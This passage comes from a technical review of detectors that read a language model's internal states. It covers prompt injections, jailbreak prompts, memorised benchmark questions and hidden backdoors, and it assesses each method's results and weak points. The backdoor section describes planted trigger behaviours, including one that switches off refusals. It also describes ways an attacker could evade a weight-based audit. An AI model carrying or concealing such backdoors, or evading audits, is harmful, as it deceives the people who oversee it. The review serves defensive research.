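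Other detectors read one hidden state instead of the trajectory. *PIShield* (2025) uses the residual stream at one chosen layer. Certain intermediate and later layers gave few errors on all the models and attacks tested. The final layer was not the best, possibly because it is specialised for predicting the next token. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trains a linear classifier at each layer on the state just before the reply begins. The labels record whether the model has encountered an injection, not whether it obeyed.

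That distinction turns out to matter. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five detectors on two recent open models, using 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts with the same layout. One detector was a classifier built on Jacobian-lens readouts. Over all attacks, its AUROC was 0.811 on Qwen3.6-35B and 0.711 on Gemma-4-26B. They then scored the attacks that succeeded separately from those that failed:

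| Detector | Qwen, succeeded | Qwen, failed | Gemma, succeeded | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Exposure classifier | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

On Gemma, the Jacobian lens does about as well as guessing at detecting the attacks that succeed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that it detects the model's recognition of an attack, since a blatant injection brings up attack-related concepts and the model can then easily refuse. Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction, comes closer to measuring whether the injected text controls the reply.

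Part of the Gemma result may come from how the attacks were worded. To get more successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey rewrote failed ones by adding a directive that presents the injected instruction as authoritative. These rewrites make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successes, while the failures kept their original wording. A detector sensitive to that directive would therefore appear sensitive to success. The pattern is the same in Qwen, where only 53 of 800 successes are rewrites, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

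The Jacobian-lens detector also uses hidden states from the reply, so it cannot block a prompt before generation starts. Gupta and Tembey cite another study in which prompt length, the text's position or its surface appearance could explain a detector's high reported AUROC.

Attempts to detect unusual inputs in general have given similarly uneven results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some combinations separated normal from unusual inputs very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

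### Jailbreaks and the trend of entropy

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. *What Intermediate Layers Know* tests whether entropy can identify such prompts. It measures logit-lens entropy at every position of the prompt in eight evenly spaced layers and computes two groups of features from each layer's sequence of values. Level features, such as the mean and the maximum, do not depend on the order of the values. Trend features measure whether entropy rises or falls as the prompt goes on.

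Suppose the entropies at five positions are 8, 7, 7.5, 6 and 5 bits. Their mean is 6.7 bits, whatever their order. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions. Entropy falls in nine of the ten pairs and rises in one, so τ = (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8. Monotonicity is the fraction of steps between neighbouring positions where entropy falls, which here is three out of four, or 0.75.

The study uses each feature directly as a score, without training a classifier. It compares three collections of harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with two collections of harmless ones. These are the average AUROCs over the six pairings, at about 69% of each model's depth:

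| Feature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Mean entropy | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
| Standard deviation of entropy | 0.638 | 0.939 | 0.585 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.712 | 0.665 | 0.842 |

The paper concludes that the trend is informative and the level mostly is not, which holds for Llama but not for Qwen or Gemma. On Qwen, a level feature (the standard deviation) does as well as monotonicity, and on Gemma another (the maximum) beats both trend features. Kendall's τ does have the advantage of scoring about the same in all three models, whereas the best level feature varies.

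The direction of the trend varies between models. In Llama and Qwen, entropy falls more steadily over harmful prompts, but in Gemma it rises. Anyone applying the method to a new model would need labelled prompts to learn which direction is suspicious. How well the method separates harmful from harmless prompts also depends on the prompt collection. On Qwen, τ separates AdvBench from one harmless set with an AUROC of 0.826, but StrongREJECT from the same set with only 0.541.

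Prompt length could explain this result, and the study has no baseline for it. Suppose entropy falls over the first 15 tokens of any text, as context builds up, and then fluctuates around a constant level. A 15-token request would have a τ of −1, and a 200-token request a τ of about −0.14, regardless of content. The maximum entropy also tends to grow with length, because a longer prompt has more positions where the model could be very uncertain. On Llama, the maximum already scores 0.930 at the first layer tested, where the model has done very little processing, so the prompts probably differ in length or vocabulary.

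The study's control supports this suspicion. It replaced the harmless prompts with harmless JailbreakBench prompts, which resemble harmful requests in topic and phrasing. Average AUROCs for monotonicity dropped to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. The paper attributes the drop to overlap between the two groups, but even complete overlap would only lower the AUROC to 0.5. On Llama, the AUROC against StrongREJECT was 0.090, so the harmless prompts nearly always scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Length could produce this reversal if the harmless prompts are shorter. Matching the groups for length would easily test this.

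The study also doesn't check whether any prompt leads a model to break its rules. Its labels are based on the request in each prompt, so a high score means at most that a prompt resembles a harmful request. Because the formula omits the final normalisation, some of the trend may come from changes in the length of the hidden-state vectors.

### Test questions the model has memorised

If a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. To look for contamination in maths problems, He and colleagues use LogitTrace, their digit-only readout, at the point where the answer should begin.

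LogitTrace assumes that a model can retrieve a stored answer without working out the steps, so the right digits should become likely early, whereas a new problem requires intermediate results first. For each layer, it records the ten digit probabilities, the highest of these, their entropy, and the change in each value from the previous layer. A small convolutional network, which looks for patterns across neighbouring layers, then classifies the resulting 24 curves.

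To build the contaminated set, He and colleagues showed each model part of a problem from Math500 or from the 1983–2024 papers of AIME, an American school competition, and kept the problems whose remaining text the model reproduced exactly. The clean set came from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, before Qwen-3-8B came out that April, although they describe all three sources as released after the models.

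For Qwen-2.5-7B, the results were:

| Method | Contaminated, flagged | Clean, flagged | Rephrased contaminated, flagged | Rephrased clean, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion | 100.0% | 11.6% | 16.7% | 3.7% |
| Perplexity | 87.6% | 1.1% | 29.2% | 0.4% |
| Similarity of repeated answers | 64.7% | 28.0% | 62.6% | 45.3% |
| LogitTrace | 95.6% | 5.6% | 63.1% | 2.2% |

The 100% in the first row is automatic because the contaminated problems were selected by exact completion. LogitTrace's advantage is on rephrased problems, where it still finds most of the contaminated ones with few false alarms. When the problems are translated into French, it finds only 20% of the contaminated ones.

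However, the contaminated and clean problems mostly come from different benchmarks, which may differ in topic, difficulty and the form of the answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, while other benchmarks also ask for fractions or formulas. A classifier that sees digit probabilities could learn such differences, and rephrasing the problems would not remove them because it left all numbers and formulas unchanged. Comparing old AIME problems with those from 2025 would remove most of these differences, although there are only 30 problems from 2025.

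A model can also commit to an answer in an early layer without having memorised the question. Belrose and colleagues compared the layer at which Pythia-12B committed to its answer to each question with the point in training at which it settled on that answer. Under the tuned lens, the two were positively correlated on all 11 tasks they report, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.66. The model tended to commit in earlier layers on questions it had learned earlier in training. An easy question of a familiar type could therefore look memorised even if the model has never seen it.

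In one comparison used to show the importance of the layer pattern, He and colleagues gave a network only each curve's average over the layers, and it scored an AUROC of 0.504. This result is less informative than it looks because they had already rescaled every curve to have an average of zero, so the network received the same input for every curve.

In a more direct test, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the target problems while the detector was kept fixed. The share of problems flagged rose from 2.2% to 45.1% as the amount of trainable adaptation grew. Training on the problems therefore changes the trajectories in the direction the detector flags, but the change may not be specific to those problems, because the flag rate on similar problems left out of the fine-tuning wasn't reported.

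In the same test, the model already completed 17.8% of the problems word for word before fine-tuning, but the detector flagged only 2.2%, so it missed at least seven in eight of the problems the model reproduced. The main experiment used exact reproduction as its criterion for contamination, yet it reported detection rates around 90%. Something other than memorisation probably contributed to that result.

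He and colleagues also applied a detector to the maths questions in MMLU, where it labelled 94.9% as seen. The model's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher on those questions than on the rest. Contamination could explain this gap, but so could the detector labelling easier questions as seen. MMLU's multiple-choice format also differs from that of the training problems.

### Backdoors in fine-tuned models

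A lens can also help to examine the effects of training even when there is no suspicious prompt to inspect. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* assumes that an auditor has a suspect model and the base model it was fine-tuned from, but knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

The method takes the matrices that write into the residual stream and subtracts the base model's weights from those of the suspect fine-tuned model. At each layer, it finds the directions in which the two models' matrices write most differently, and uses a lens to convert these directions into ranked lists of words. The auditor reads the lists for several layers and looks for words that keep appearing, rather than following a single answer from layer to layer.

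The paper tests this on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of which makes the model bring up whales. It compares the weight-based lists with two alternatives. One averages the difference between the two models' hidden states on ordinary text, and the other compares only their output probabilities. The table gives the best rank of a whale-related word among about 72,600, combined over the layers where a method has them:

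| Method | Plain backdoor | Hidden on ordinary prompts | Internal units reordered | Writing matrices left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, Jacobian lens | 43 | 18 | 432 | 2,327 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Hidden states, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs, no lens | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

With the J++-lens, the weight comparison ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But on the plain backdoor, comparing outputs works just as well and needs no lens. The weight comparison is most useful when the attacker has trained the model not to favour the telltale words on ordinary prompts. An attacker can defeat the weight comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which doesn't change its behaviour, or by training only the matrices that read from the residual stream. An auditor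 therefore needs to compare both weights and outputs.

The most important comparison is with control models, which were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. In one version of a backdoor that switches off refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. Their high ranks reflected a change in how the model refuses, which harmless safety training can also cause. A model fine-tuned openly to discuss whales would probably produce the same list of words as the whale backdoor.

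Computing these ranks also requires knowing the target word, so they can be used to compare methods but don't give a detection rate. The backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data. A real attacker could hide a few among many ordinary examples, and the largest weight changes would then mostly reflect the ordinary training.

### How often a flag would be right

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how rare its target is. LogitTrace flagged 95.6% of contaminated questions and 5.6% of clean ones on Qwen-2.5-7B. If those rates held for any set of 10,000 questions, the flags would divide as follows:

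| Share contaminated | Contaminated, flagged | Clean, flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,780 | 280 | 94% |
| 10% | 956 | 504 | 65% |
| 1% | 96 | 554 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 559 | 2% |

If 1% of 10,000 questions are contaminated, for example, the detector flags about 96 of the 100 contaminated questions and 554 (5.6%) of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 96 of the 650 flags, or about 15%, are right. He et al. report that 97.3% of flags were right in their own test, which implies that it had roughly two contaminated questions for every clean one.

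If 1% of questions are contaminated and the detection rate stays the same, the false-positive rate would have to fall to just below 1% for half the flags to be correct. A stricter threshold could help, but more contaminated questions would go undetected. He and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, a criterion that doesn't account for how rare contaminated questions are.

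Prompt injections are likely to be much rarer than contaminated questions in most uses. Suppose every injected prompt scores higher than exactly 99.7% of clean ones. The AUROC is then 0.997, as in the experiment by Pettyjohn and colleagues, and catching every injection means flagging 0.3% of clean prompts too. If one prompt in 10,000 contains an injection, there are about 30 false alarms for each injection caught. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check, but not if it blocks the user.

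Judging many inputs together can be easier than judging one. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports better results from scoring whole batches than single inputs. At LogitTrace's rates, a clean benchmark of 500 questions would produce about 28 flags and a half-contaminated one about 253. But this comparison is reliable only if the false-positive rate is similar on the new benchmark. The same detector design flagged 5.6% of clean problems in its own test set and 94.9% of MMLU's maths questions. The number of false positives among the MMLU flags is unknown because we don't know which questions the model had seen.
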